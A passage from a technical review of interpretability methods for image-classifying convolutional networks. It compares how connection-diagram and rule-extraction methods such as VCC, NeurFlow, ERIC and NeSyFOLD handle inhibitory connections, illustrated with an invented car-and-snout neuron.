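If the car logit is 2 and the dog logit is 1, the probability of "car" is 0.73. If a snout, which has no connection to the car logit, then raises the dog logit to 3, the probability of "car" falls to 0.27. An attribution to the probability would show snout inhibiting car, and an ablation would confirm it, but a diagram of the weights would show only an excitatory edge from snout to dog. Dhamdhere and colleagues avoid this by measuring the score before the softmax.

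Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a negative weight to one logit does not necessarily make that class less likely. If a snout lowers the car logit by 1.2 and the truck logit by 2, the probability of "car" relative to "truck" rises by a factor of about 2.2. For the output layer, the informative quantity is therefore the difference between two classes' logits.

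Leino and colleagues use such a comparison, but subtract probabilities instead of logits. For a photograph of a sports car, the two channels that most influenced the answer "sports car" responded to the wheel and the side of the car, which most cars have. The channel that most favoured "sports car" over "convertible" responded to the hard top.

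## Assembling a connection diagram for a whole network

Two neighbouring layers of 512 channels have 512 × 512 = 262,144 connections between them, so nobody can examine a whole network one connection at a time. Several research groups have therefore written programs that select which connections to draw and find images to label the neurons at each end. Most draw only the part of the network that handles one class, concept or picture. They also tend to lose information about inhibition, often through a small technical choice such as taking an absolute value or keeping only the highest scores.

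### Concepts as clusters of image regions

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, do not use neurons as nodes. A node in their diagram is the centre of a cluster of similar image regions, so one concept can be spread over many neurons. Each diagram covers one class and starts from 50 images of it:

1. Begin at the last of the chosen layers and split each image into regions with similar activations. Split each region again using the activations of the layer before, and continue down to the first chosen layer.
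2. Cut out every region, blank the rest of the image and run the result through the network.
3. Sort the regions of each layer into 25 clusters and discard those with too few images. The centre of each remaining cluster is a concept.
4. Calculate an edge from each earlier concept to each later one.

Kowal and colleagues compute the edges by generalising testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), an older method that measures how a concept affects the score of a class. They train a linear classifier to separate the earlier concept's regions from random images. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary points towards more of that concept. For each region of the later concept, they calculate whether a small step in this direction brings the later layer's activations closer to the later concept's centre. If it does, the sensitivity is supposed to be positive.

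edge weight = regions of the later concept with positive sensitivity / all regions of the later concept

The VGG16 diagram for "tow truck", for example, shows wheels and patches of asphalt feeding into a later concept that looks like a wheel on the road. The diagrams contain fewer concepts towards the output. In ResNet-50, they have about ten concepts in the first of four layers and three in the last, which usually correspond to the object and its background.

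Kowal and colleagues tested the nodes and the edges separately. To test the nodes, they picked a random concept in each of four layers and subtracted its direction from the activations. Accuracy over 50 ImageNet classes fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. But random directions are a weak baseline, because subtracting a concept also lowers activity across the whole layer, which subtracting a random direction doesn't do. This happens because activations after ReLU are never negative, so every cluster centre points partly towards high activity in general. Subtracting concepts from another class would have been a fairer comparison.

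For the edges, they averaged the weights along all routes from a concept to the class and called the result the concept's path strength. They then showed the network the concept's regions on their own and added up the class scores. Path strength and total score were positively correlated in every architecture they report. However, a concept with many regions can have a high total simply because the scores are added, not averaged. Depth could also produce some of the correlation. In ResNet-50, the average region grows from 4% of the image in the first layer to 48% in the last, so regions from later layers probably get higher class scores. The edges into the class are also the strongest.

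On one graphics processor, the method takes about 15 minutes to build a diagram for four layers and 36 hours for all layers. Kowal and colleagues used it to study a picture of a tricycle that ResNet-50 had mistaken for a rickshaw. Most of the picture's regions, including the collapsible hood, were closer to concepts in the rickshaw diagram than to concepts in the tricycle diagram. Because the two diagrams are separate, neither contains an edge that could represent the hood as evidence against "tricycle".

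### Whether a score below one half means inhibition

The printed formula for the sensitivity does not match its description. The formula takes the gradient of the distance between the later layer's activations and the later concept's centre. Suppose the later layer has a single neuron, the concept's centre is at 1, and a region produces an activation of 0.4, which is 0.6 from the centre. If more of the earlier concept raises the activation to 0.5, the distance falls to 0.5 and the sensitivity is negative. According to the description, it should be positive because the region has moved closer to the later concept.

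The pseudocode in the appendix uses the same distance, but counts sensitivities above 1 where the main text counts those above 0. For the last edge, from a concept to the class, Kowal and colleagues use ordinary TCAV, where a positive value means the concept raises the class score. If these definitions are taken literally, a weight of 0.9 would mean mostly "pushes away" between hidden layers but mostly "raises" at the output. A minus sign is probably missing in print. The path-strength test can't confirm this, since the last edge alone might produce the correlation. Anyone who wants to read signs from these diagrams should first check the code, or run it on a connection whose sign they know.

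If the description is right, 0.5 is the neutral value, and a weight of 0.1 means that increasing the earlier concept moves 90% of the regions away from the later one, which looks like inhibition. Kowal and colleagues keep such edges because their two-sided significance test removes only weights that cannot be distinguished from 0.5. The edge weights in the first layer of ResNet-50 average 0.414, so many must be below 0.5. But the diagrams use darker lines for larger weights, so a reader would mistake an edge of 0.1 for a weak contribution.

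A low weight is still only a hint of inhibition. The weight counts the direction of each step and ignores its size, so 0.1 could mean ten large steps towards the concept and ninety tiny ones away. Moving away from the concept's centre also doesn't always mean lower activation. In the example with one neuron, a region with an activation of 1.3 is already past the centre, so raising it to 1.4 increases the distance even though the earlier concept excites the neuron.

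The choice of images is a bigger obstacle. All the concepts in a diagram for "car" come from pictures of cars, few of which show a dog's snout. The diagram is therefore likely to lack nodes for the most important inhibitors of the class, such as snouts, however its edges are interpreted. At most, a low weight might show that one car part counts against another.

### Following a neuron forwards

*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) again uses single channels as nodes and builds a diagram for one picture. The method starts with neurons whose activation on that picture is in the top 1% compared with their activation on other images. From each of these it looks for connected neurons in the next layer, then continues from those until no further connections qualify. One picture gives several small circuits. A photograph of a scoreboard gave 17, including one for flags and one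 for a clock.

A connection has to pass two tests. The first, the neuron sensitivity score, is an ablation:

sensitivity(A, B) = max(0, B's activation − B's activation with A set to zero)

Kwon and colleagues then divide each score by the sum of the scores. The second test, the semantic flow score, checks whether the two neurons respond to similar images:

semantic flow(A, B) = images among the top images of both A and B / top images of A

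They set the sensitivity threshold with a statistical method for extreme values and recommend starting from the 90th to 95th percentile. For semantic flow, the threshold is the average score in the target layer.

To validate the circuits, they switched off all the neurons in them on 100 ImageNet images and recorded the average logit, the class score before the softmax. They compared this with the result of switching off the same number of neurons, chosen either at random or from outside the circuits.

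| Network | Unchanged | Random neurons off | Circuit neurons off | Neurons outside the circuits off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 15.66 | 6.41 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 13.80 | 6.18 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 19.03 | 12.93 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 15.01 | 12.95 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly contain neurons that matter for the picture. But the method starts from the most active neurons, and random neurons are often inactive, so a large difference between the two is unsurprising. Comparing the circuits with other, equally active neurons would show how much the connections contribute. Loosening the sensitivity threshold also barely changed the drop in ResNet-50, which suggests that this test can't distinguish a well-chosen set of connections from a much larger one.

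Kwon and colleagues also removed edges one at a time in the last block of ResNet-50, strongest first, and performance fell steadily. An earlier method by Rajaram and colleagues, described below, gave slightly steeper curves, so its ranking found influential edges a little sooner. In a study with 33 people, 70% thought the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than the connectome. This result is useful for judging readability, but people can't see from a diagram whether it leaves something out.

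### How the snout disappears

The sensitivity score sets every negative value to zero because Kwon and colleagues want to focus on positive relationships. For the invented car neuron and the photograph of the dog leaning out of a parked car, it gives the following results before division by the sum.

| Earlier neuron | Effect on the pre-activation | Score | Effect on the output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
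| Wheel | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Window | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Snout | −1.2 | 0 | −1.1 | 0 |

The snout has the largest effect of the three, but its edge is missing whether the method measures outputs or pre-activations. If the method measures outputs, the wheel and window edges are missing too. If it measures pre-activations, the diagram shows a wheel and a window exciting a car neuron that is off, but doesn't show why it is off.

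Dividing by the sum can make the picture more misleading. Suppose the snout also raises a dog neuron by 0.9, and the dog and car neurons are the only two in the next layer. The snout's scores are 0.9 for dog and 0 for car, which become 1 and 0 after the division. The snout now appears to only support "dog", although its effect on the car neuron is larger.

Removing the max(0, …) from the formula would not by itself restore the edge, because inhibitory connections also tend to fail the second test. If the ten images that most excite the snout neuron all show dogs, and the ten that most excite the car neuron all show cars, the overlap is 0/10. A wheel neuron that shares six of its top ten images with the car neuron scores 0.6. Semantic flow therefore gives higher scores to pairs that are active together, and a strong inhibitor and its target usually are not.

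An example from Kwon and colleagues shows what this leaves out. ResNet-50 had mistaken a schipperke, a small black dog, for a soccer ball. Kwon and colleagues found a circuit of neurons for soccer balls in the last block, and when they switched these neurons off one by one, the logit for "schipperke" rose. The neurons had therefore been inhibiting the correct class, at least on balance. The experiment revealed this only because they measured the effect on the logit separately, since the circuit's edges could not have shown it.

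### Groups of neurons with signed edges

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sign for longer. The method works backwards from the output for a class. For each neuron, it takes the 50 image patches that excite the neuron most, cut at several sizes from images that the network assigns to the class. It then uses integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path, to calculate how much each neuron in the previous layer contributes on those patches. It keeps the 16 neurons with the largest contributions, positive or negative, and repeats the procedure for each to build a tree.

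To deal with neurons that respond to several things, they sort each neuron's 50 patches into clusters of similar patches and calculate a separate edge for each cluster:

edge weight = contribution of the earlier neuron / sum of the absolute contributions of all the neurons kept

Finally, they merge neurons with similar clusters into groups, which are the nodes of the finished diagram. The edge between two groups is the sum of the edges between their members.

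Since only the denominator uses absolute values, an inhibitory connection has a negative weight. Such connections are rare, however, because the patches that most excite a neuron are, almost by definition, those where little inhibits it. Suppose the patches for the car neuron show wheels and windows clearly but activate the snout neuron at only 0.1, perhaps because of a dark door handle. The contributions are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.12, and the edge weights are 0.53, 0.39 and −0.08. The sign is correct, but the snout looks unimportant, and in a layer with hundreds of channels it would probably not rank in the top 16.

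Merging neurons into groups can remove the remaining edges. If one neuron in a group has an edge of +0.3 to another group and a second neuron has an edge of −0.3, the groups appear unconnected. Cao and colleagues found that summing the edges predicted a group's influence better than averaging them, but positive and negative effects cancel with both methods.

Their main tests concern which neurons matter, and the results are good. They measured how many of a neuron's top 50 patches stayed in its top 50 after they switched off a set of neurons in the previous layer. Switching off the neurons chosen by the method almost always displaced more patches than switching off a random set. At one late layer of GoogLeNet, switching off the chosen neurons reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while switching off random neurons had little effect. A neuron's contribution also correlated with the number of patches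 its removal displaced, at above 0.6 in every layer. Only this last test bears on the edges, and because it uses the absolute values of the contributions, it supports the strength of the edges but doesn't test their sign.

The automatic labels are also poorly suited to inhibition. Cao and colleagues give the patches of each group to GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, and ask it to explain how the later group arises from the earlier ones. The prompt states that the lower-level features "combine to form the higher level feature". GPT-4o may answer that a group doesn't match, but the prompt offers no way to describe a feature that counts against another. In a diagram of a shark, an inhibitor would therefore be labeled either as part of the shark or as a group that doesn't match.

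### Tracing a circuit from example pictures

An earlier method produces a single circuit from a handful of pictures of a concept. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, calculate for every pair of channels in neighbouring layers

attribution(A, B) = absolute activation of A × gradient of the size of B's activations with respect to A

where "size" means the square root of the sum of the squared values over all positions. They average this over the pictures. The algorithm picks a fixed number of channels per layer, choosing those with the largest total attribution to the channels already selected in the neighbouring layer, and sweeps back and forth until the selection stops changing.

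The gradient can be negative, so the method does calculate inhibition. The selection then discards it. Take the car with the half-hidden snout, where wheel, window and snout contribute 0.8, 0.6 and −0.6, and add a road neuron that contributes 0.1. If the circuit has room for three channels, the algorithm keeps wheel, window and road. It prefers a neuron that hardly matters to one that removes more than a third of the excitation, because it ranks by value and not by magnitude. (The square in the formula causes a separate difficulty if someone applies it before ReLU. A pre-activation that falls from −1 to −3 becomes larger in size, so an inhibitor would look like an exciter.)

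The results the method does give are convincing because, for the excitatory part of one circuit, they agree with those of a quite different approach. Rajaram and colleagues ran their method on 100 pictures of cars, using five channels per layer, and recovered every neuron of the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by reading the weights of InceptionV1. They also found further neurons selective for cars.

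They also built a test where they knew which concepts the network should use. Each picture in their CatFish dataset combines objects from two ImageNet classes, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, and the network has to name the pair. When they cut the circuit for "sports car" and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it no longer recognised the car and became roughly equally likely to choose any class that includes a loafer. Cutting a circuit made of the neurons with the largest weights had almost no effect.

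Despite this last result, weights are evidently a fair guide to what feeds a particular neuron. Cao and colleagues ranked the inputs to a given later neuron once by weight and once by contribution, and switched off the top 16 in each ranking. Compared with the ranking by contribution, the ranking by weight left only 1.3 percentage points more of the neuron's top patches in place in GoogLeNet, and 8.2 points more in ResNet-50. But weights can't show which neurons a network uses for tabby cats, because they are the same for every picture.

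Rajaram and colleagues then used their method to repair CLIP, which can mistake a red traffic light for a green one if the picture contains the words "green traffic light". They used 50 images to find a circuit for text, and removing it raised accuracy on such pictures from 3% to 87%. The excitatory half of the diagram was enough for this repair because the problem was unwanted evidence for the wrong answer.

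### Edges made of correlations

The remaining methods run many images through the network and record whether two values rise and fall together, rather than measuring how one neuron affects another. Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, call the result a co-activation graph. They average each channel over all positions and calculate the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares how the images rank by each neuron's activation. Undirected edges can connect any two neurons, including two in the same layer.

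These edges have signs at first, but a negative sign doesn't mean inhibition. Snout and car neurons would be negatively correlated in most collections of photographs even if they weren't connected, because dogs and cars seldom appear in the same picture. The sign can also be the opposite of the connection's effect. Suppose half the images show empty fields, where the snout and car neurons are both at 0, and half show a car with a half-hidden snout, where both are at 0.5, as in the previous section. The correlation between the two neurons is then +1, although the connection has a weight of −1.2.

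In practice, Horta and colleagues drop the negative edges by keeping only correlations above 0.3. They chose this threshold by hand to make the graph sparse but keep it connected. For MobileNetV2, trained on ten classes of small photographs, the graph has 4,012 nodes and 184,144 edges, about 2% of all possible pairs. That is still far too many to inspect by eye, so they analyse the graph with algorithms. One algorithm, which searches for closely connected groups, put the four vehicles together and split the six animals into two groups. When they set it to look for larger groups, the two animal groups merged.

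They also tested whether central nodes matter, using PageRank, which gives a node a high score if its neighbours have high scores. On all three datasets they tried, accuracy fell quickly when they removed the neurons with the highest PageRank first, and much later when they removed those with the lowest first. Adding up a node's edges was a less reliable guide to its importance, and on one dataset it gave the opposite result.

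*ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) applies correlation to named concepts defined in advance, for example 21 for handwritten digits, ranging from "vertical stroke" to "digit 7". For each filter, the method generates an image of the pattern the filter has learned, lays it over the input picture and runs the result through the network. A final component, trained for this purpose, then scores each concept. Each node is a concept at a particular filter. The edge between two nodes in neighbouring layers is the absolute value of the Spearman correlation between their scores over many pictures, so correlations of −0.8 and +0.8 produce the same edge.

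Restoring the sign would not help much. The concept scores at each position come from a softmax, so a rise in one forces others down, and negative correlations would appear even if no filter inhibited another. Positive correlations can also arise without a connection, because both filters' scores come from the same pictures. A picture of a 7 will tend to score highly for "digit 7" whichever filter's pattern is laid over it.

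Mu and colleagues have evidence that the edges are more than this. They trained a three-layer network to tell even digits from odd ones, then deleted weights between filters. Accuracy fell to chance, about 50%, after they removed roughly 30% of the weights between filters that the method had linked. It was still around 60% after they removed nearly 95% of the weights between unlinked filters. The linked filters therefore include the ones this network relies on to classify digits.

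The second experiment, on carnivores and herbivores, is harder to interpret. Removing linked weights lowered accuracy to about 40%, which Mu and colleagues take as a sign of damaged reasoning because it is worse than guessing. But the classes were split 60 to 40, so a broken network that always chose the smaller class would also score 40%. Both networks were very small, and nobody has shown that the method works on one the size of ResNet-50.

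A connection diagram needs edges between layers as well as named concepts. *HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) links neurons to a predefined hierarchy of concepts that runs from "canine" up to "animal", but it treats each layer separately and scores each neuron by the absolute size of its contribution. Its results could label the nodes of a diagram, but they don't include edges between layers.

Two papers from November 2026 show other limits of graphs that link any pair of neurons. *ConwayNet* (2026) examines networks in which neighbouring neurons inhibit one another, but it also builds its co-activation graphs from positive correlations. Graphs of the same convolutional network made from two separate sets of test images had an overlap of only 0.57 to 0.59, so much of such a graph depends on the images used. Another 2026 paper, *Certified Circuits*, offers guarantees to address instability in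 circuits. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) draws an edge between two neurons when changing the input to suppress one affects the other. In a small network built by hand, four of every ten edges ran from one layer to the next, two stayed within a layer, and four ran backwards. These edges describe real dependencies between neurons, but signals in the network only travel forwards, so six in ten of the edges can't be connections.

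### Choosing a method when inhibition matters

| Method | Node | Edge | Sign | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome, Kowal and colleagues | Cluster of image regions | Share of regions that move closer to the later concept | Partly kept: a weight below 0.5 may mean inhibition | 15 minutes for four layers, 36 hours for all |
| Granular circuits, Kwon and colleagues | Channel | Drop in the later neuron after ablation | Lost: negative values become 0 | One ablation per neuron and picture |
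| NeurFlow, Cao and colleagues | Group of channels | Integrated gradients on the most exciting patches | Kept, but effects can cancel within a group | 50 gradient steps on 50 patches per later neuron |
| Visual circuits, Rajaram and colleagues | Channel | Activation × gradient | Calculated, then lost in the selection | One gradient per later channel and picture |
| ConceptFlow, Mu and colleagues | Concept at a filter | Absolute correlation | Lost | One run per filter and picture, plus concept labels |
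| Co-activation graph, Horta and colleagues | Neuron | Correlation | Lost at the threshold, and not a sign of effect | One run per picture, then every pair of neurons |

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses plus and minus signs differently, attaching +1, −1 or 0 to each concept in an explanation. A −1 for "snout" means that the concept is negatively present in the model's internal description of the image, not that a snout lowers the score for "car".

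None of the six methods in the table is a good way to find inhibition as published. NeurFlow is the best one to use unchanged, because only it gives signed effects between individual hidden neurons. These effects are better read before the neurons are merged into groups, and a missing inhibitor is better treated as unknown than as absent. For finding only what supports an answer, Rajaram and colleagues' method is simpler and has better experimental evidence.

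With a few changes, the ablation score of Kwon and colleagues would suit inhibition better than any of these. The changes are to leave out the max(0, …), measure the later neuron's pre-activation instead of its output, and apply the semantic flow test only to positive edges. The choice of images matters as much as the formula, and they should include other classes and especially tense images. The diagram should reserve separate places for the strongest exciters and the strongest inhibitors, so that a road neuron at 0.1 cannot displace a snout neuron at −0.6. To save time, one can pick candidate inhibitors by the most negative weights between neighbouring layers, which can be read directly from the network, and run the ablations only on those.

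## Turning the connections into logical rules or arguments

A logical rule such as "car if wheel and not snout" shows how evidence from several concepts combines. A diagram in which wheel and window excite car, and snout inhibits it, leaves open whether a wheel is enough without a window, or whether a snout outweighs both. Researchers have extracted rules from small neural networks since the 1990s, at first mostly by describing the strongly weighted connections between adjacent layers. *ERIC: Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) extended the idea to several layers of a convolutional network, and its method became the starting point for later rule extractors.

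### How ERIC works

ERIC turns every neuron into a statement that is true or false for a given image, then looks for rules that connect these statements.

1. Run the training images through the network. For each neuron and image, add up the absolute activations over all positions to get a single number.
2. Average this number over all training images and use the mean as the neuron's threshold. The neuron is true on images above the threshold and false on the rest.
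3. For each neuron, grow a decision tree that predicts its truth value from the truth values in the layer before. At each branch, the tree picks the condition, positive or negated, that best separates the true cases from the false ones. Start with the output classes and work backwards.
4. Turn each path that ends in "true" into a rule. A neuron counts as false if none of its rules applies.
5. Simplify. For example, "car if wheel and window" and "car if wheel and not window" become "car if wheel".
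6. Label each neuron by hand, using the ten training images with the highest totals.

To classify a new image, the network runs as usual up to the first layer that the rules cover. The activations in that layer become true or false values, and the rules determine the class from them. A maximum tree depth and a minimum share of images per branch keep the rules short.

The procedure never looks at the weights between neurons, which matters for how we can read a "not".

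### The car neuron as two rules

Suppose all eight combinations of wheel, window and snout are equally common. Without a snout, the invented car neuron outputs 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.1, and with one it always outputs 0. Its mean output is 1.9/8 = 0.2375, so the neuron is true when there is a window, a wheel or both, but no snout. Each of the three inputs is 1 in half the pictures, so its threshold is 0.5.

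The tree asks about the snout first, because all four pictures with a snout are false and three of the four without one are true. It then asks about the wheel and finally about the window. Two paths end in "true": "wheel and not snout", and "window and not wheel and not snout". The "not wheel" is superfluous because the first rule already covers pictures with a wheel. Without it, the rules are:

- car if wheel and not snout
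- car if window and not snout

ERIC's simplification would not remove the "not wheel", because it only merges rules that are otherwise identical. Extracted rules can therefore negate a concept that excites the neuron, just because of the order in which the tree tested the concepts.

The two rules are correct for all eight pictures. Unlike the signs of the weights, they show that either car part is enough and that a snout overrides both. But they leave out the sizes of the weights, so wheel (0.8) and window (0.6) look equally important, and a snout weight of −100 would give the same rules as −1.2. Leaving out the sizes causes errors when a concept is only partly visible.

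| Picture | Pre-activation of the car neuron | Network: above 0.2375? | Answer of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, snout at 0.5 | −0.1 | No | Car |
| Wheel and window, snout at 0.6 | 0.38 | Yes | No car |

In the first picture, the snout is not above its threshold, so the rules leave it out even though it turns the neuron off. In the second, the rules count the snout as fully present even though the car parts outweigh it.

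The rules also depend on the mix of images. If we add two more pictures with a wheel, a window and no snout, the mean rises to 4.1/10 = 0.41. A window alone gives 0.3, which now counts as false. The only remaining rule is "car if wheel and not snout", although the window's weight is still 0.6.

### Why "not snout" need not mean inhibition

Since the trees are learned only from which neurons are true together, a negated condition shows a correlation, like an edge in a co-activation graph. Suppose we delete the connection from snout to car, then collect 50 photographs of cars and 50 of dogs on grass. The snout neuron is true exactly when the car neuron is false, so "car if not snout" and "car if wheel" both fit all 100 photographs, and the tree may use either. Both rules still fit if we restore the connection, so the tree may also leave out a strong inhibitor. Only tense images, such as the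 dog in the parked car, can distinguish the two cases. With the inhibitory connection, the car neuron is false for these images, so "car if wheel" fails. Without it, the car neuron is true, so "car if not snout" fails.

In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) make the meaning of such conditions more precise by measuring whether a concept, or its absence, is necessary or sufficient for a class. For the car neuron, the absence of a snout is necessary but not sufficient, and a wheel is neither. They call these relations causal but determine them on a sample of typical images, so they cannot rule out mere correlation either.

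### ERIC on road scenes

Townsend and colleagues trained VGG16 on photographs of three kinds of road scene at a time, chosen from five. They got the best results with rules from the last convolutional layer and trees of depth 5. These are four of the ten combinations:

| Scenes | Test accuracy of the network | Test accuracy of the rules | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, driveway, forest road | 90.2% | 81.6% | 31 |
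| Desert road, forest road, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 36 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 25 |
| Driveway, forest road, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 33 |

The rules lose about 10 percentage points on average over all ten combinations, but the loss ranges from almost nothing to 21 points. The rules are compact, and those for desert roads, forest roads and streets use only 33 of the layer's 512 neurons.

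One of these rules classifies a scene as a street if there is a crowd and no grass. Another classifies it as a desert road if there is grass but no tree trunks, tree tops or other trees. Townsend and colleagues point out that a person would not reason this way, but the rules make sense for a network trained only on these three kinds of scene. They also show a forest road that both the network and the rules misclassified as a desert road. There was grass beside the road, and the few trees were apparently not enough to activate the tree neurons. Shared mistakes are better evidence that the rules reflect the network's reasoning than shared correct answers, which any good classifier would produce, but the paper shows only three such mistakes.

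These rules link the last convolutional layer directly to the class, skipping the fully connected layers. "Not grass" therefore summarises everything those layers do with the grass neuron, and no single weight corresponds to it. To relate hidden neurons to one another, as a connection diagram does, ERIC has to chain rules over several layers. Townsend and colleagues tried this by adding one layer at a time, from the 13th back to the 8th. Accuracy fell as they added layers, probably because each conversion to true or false discards information. The number of conditions also grew exponentially, even though they had made the trees stop branching much earlier. ERIC is therefore much better at summarising one late layer than at describing a network layer by layer.

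### Greyness in chest X-rays

*Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ngan, Garcez and Townsend, 2022) applied ERIC to X-rays of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and COVID-19, where rules with at most three conditions were enough.

| Task | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the rules | Same answer as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 95.4% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
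| COVID-19 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The last column shows the rules' fidelity, which measures how well their answers agree with the network's, not whether they follow the network's steps. The results are much better than for road scenes, but each task has only two classes, and the validation sets had about 80 images.

To label the neurons, Ngan and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the ten X-rays that excited it most. This works because frontal X-rays show the lungs and heart in roughly the same place. They sorted the averages into clusters that matched anatomical regions. In the networks for pleural effusion, 66% of the neurons matched no clear region.

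One rule for COVID-19 has a positive condition for haziness around the lower spine and two negated conditions. The neuron in the first negated condition is less active when the outer edge of the lungs is hazy, so "not" here indicates that a symptom is present. The neuron in the second responds to the greyness of the image, and there is no medical justification for using that in the rule. Ngan and colleagues conclude that the network may have learned a shortcut. This is plausible because the healthy and COVID-19 X-rays came from different collections, which they acknowledge may differ in image quality.

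Their ablations cast some doubt on how much the network relies on greyness. Switching off the whole cluster without a clear region, which includes the greyness neuron, had a negligible effect on accuracy for COVID-19. The tree may use greyness because it separates the two collections well, even if the network's diagnosis hardly depends on it. Other neurons could also have compensated for the missing cluster. Changing the greyness of X-rays and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test. The rule is still useful because it drew attention to a suspicious difference in the data.

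### Later rule extractors

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) replaces ERIC's decision trees with an algorithm that learns default rules with exceptions, such as "it flies if it is a bird, unless it is a penguin". The algorithm first looks for conditions that cover many images of a class and few others. It then swaps the two sets of images and searches for exceptions in the same way. For the car neuron, this could give "car if wheel, unless snout". An exception resembles an inhibitory connection, but the algorithm learns it from the same kind of true-or-false table, so it could equally be a correlation.

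NeSyFOLD also labels each neuron automatically, by comparing the ten images that excite it most with their pixel-level labels. The table shows averages over seven image datasets of scenes and traffic signs. "Sparse training" makes only a few neurons respond strongly to each class.

| Method | Accuracy of the rules | Neurons used | Conditions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERIC | 0.72 | 71 | 211 |
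| NeSyFOLD | 0.75 | 63 | 120 |
| NeSyFOLD with sparse training | 0.78 | 20 | 36 |

The reduction in size is convincing, but the gain in accuracy may come partly from better networks. Padalkar and colleagues started from a VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet and took ERIC's results from earlier papers, because ERIC's code is proprietary. On images of desert roads, driveways and highways, NeSyFOLD's rules were 79% accurate and ERIC's were 75% accurate. But NeSyFOLD's network was 89% accurate and ERIC's about 84%, so NeSyFOLD's rules lost slightly more accuracy relative to their network. With ten kinds of indoor scene, even the best rules were only 44% accurate, compared with 70% for the network.

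Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, attribute these losses to converting activations to true or false after training. They therefore assign a few neurons to each class and train the network to push these towards 1 on images of that class and all other neurons towards 0, so that rounding discards little information. Compared with NeSyFOLD with sparse training, accuracy rose by 9% on average and the rule set shrank by 53%, which brought the rules' accuracy within 3% of the original network's. However, the rules describe a network trained to make them easier to extract. A negated condition in such a network probably means little more than that the neurons assigned to another class are off.

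*NeSyFOLD* remains a standard reference, and the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to explain rule extraction from convolutional networks. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in ViTs* (2025) applies the approach to vision transformers and reports that the rules are more accurate on average than an ordinary transformer. Higher accuracy is useful in a classifier, but rules that correct a model's mistakes do not exactly reproduce its behavior.

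*NEUROLOGIC* (2025) is a clear example of how negated conditions can arise without inhibition. It records every pattern of true and false neurons that occurs on images of a class and turns each pattern into a rule, with a "not" for every false neuron. If no photograph of a car contains a snout, every rule for "car" initially includes "not snout", whatever the weights are. A decision tree then condenses the rules.

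There is also a way to keep the numbers. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, put a tree on top of convolutional layers in which each branch weighs a few neurons together. For the invented car neuron, a single branch would be enough:

car if 0.8 × wheel + 0.6 × window − 1.2 × snout > 0.5375

This condition is the neuron's threshold of 0.2375 with the bias moved to the other side. It is also correct for partly hidden snouts, and it shows that a snout counts for more than a wheel. But it is harder to read than "wheel and not snout", and with dozens of terms it would be no easier to understand than the network.

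### Rules about where the concepts are

ERIC adds up a neuron's activations over all positions, so a wheel above a window counts the same as a wheel below one. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, address this with a method called CoReX. It works backwards from the network's answer to calculate how much each neuron in the last convolutional layer contributed, with a positive or negative sign. It keeps the neurons with the largest contributions, outlines the regions of the image they respond to, and records how these regions are arranged. A program then learns rules that separate the images the network assigned to one class from those it assigned to another. For example, an image shows a teapot and not a vase if the spout is to the right of the handle and both contribute positively. (This rule covers only teapots that face right.)

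In one test, Finzel and colleagues used artificial faces whose eyes, nose and mouth were either in their normal places or swapped. Both classes contain the same parts, so a list of parts cannot separate them, but a rule about their arrangement can. They report that the rules' outputs match those of the networks.

A negative sign in CoReX is closer to inhibition than "not" is in ERIC. ERIC's "not snout" means that the snout neuron is below its threshold, whereas a negative sign on "snout" in CoReX means that a snout is in the picture and lowers the score for the class. A CoReX rule can therefore describe a car recognised despite a snout. However, the sign gives the effect along the whole route from the last convolutional layer to the class, so it does not show which connection is inhibitory.

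### Neurons as arguments

Logical rules discard the weights, but argumentation frameworks can keep them. Computer scientists use these frameworks to model debates as graphs in which arguments attack or support one another. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, showed that some neural networks already have this form. In his version, the framework consists of:

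- a set of arguments, one for each neuron
- a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument, which is its strength before any other argument counts
- edges with weights, where a negative weight means attack and a positive one support

The final strength of an argument follows from its base score and the strengths of the arguments that point to it:

strength = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = ln(base score / (1 − base score)) + the sum of weight × strength over all incoming edges

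The logarithm equals the neuron's bias, and the outer function is the logistic function, an older alternative to ReLU that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Calculating the strengths is therefore the same as running the network, provided it is a layered network that uses the logistic function. If the car neuron used this function, its bias of −0.3 would correspond to a base score of 0.43.

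| Picture | z | Strength of "car" | Output with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.3 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Snout | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0 |
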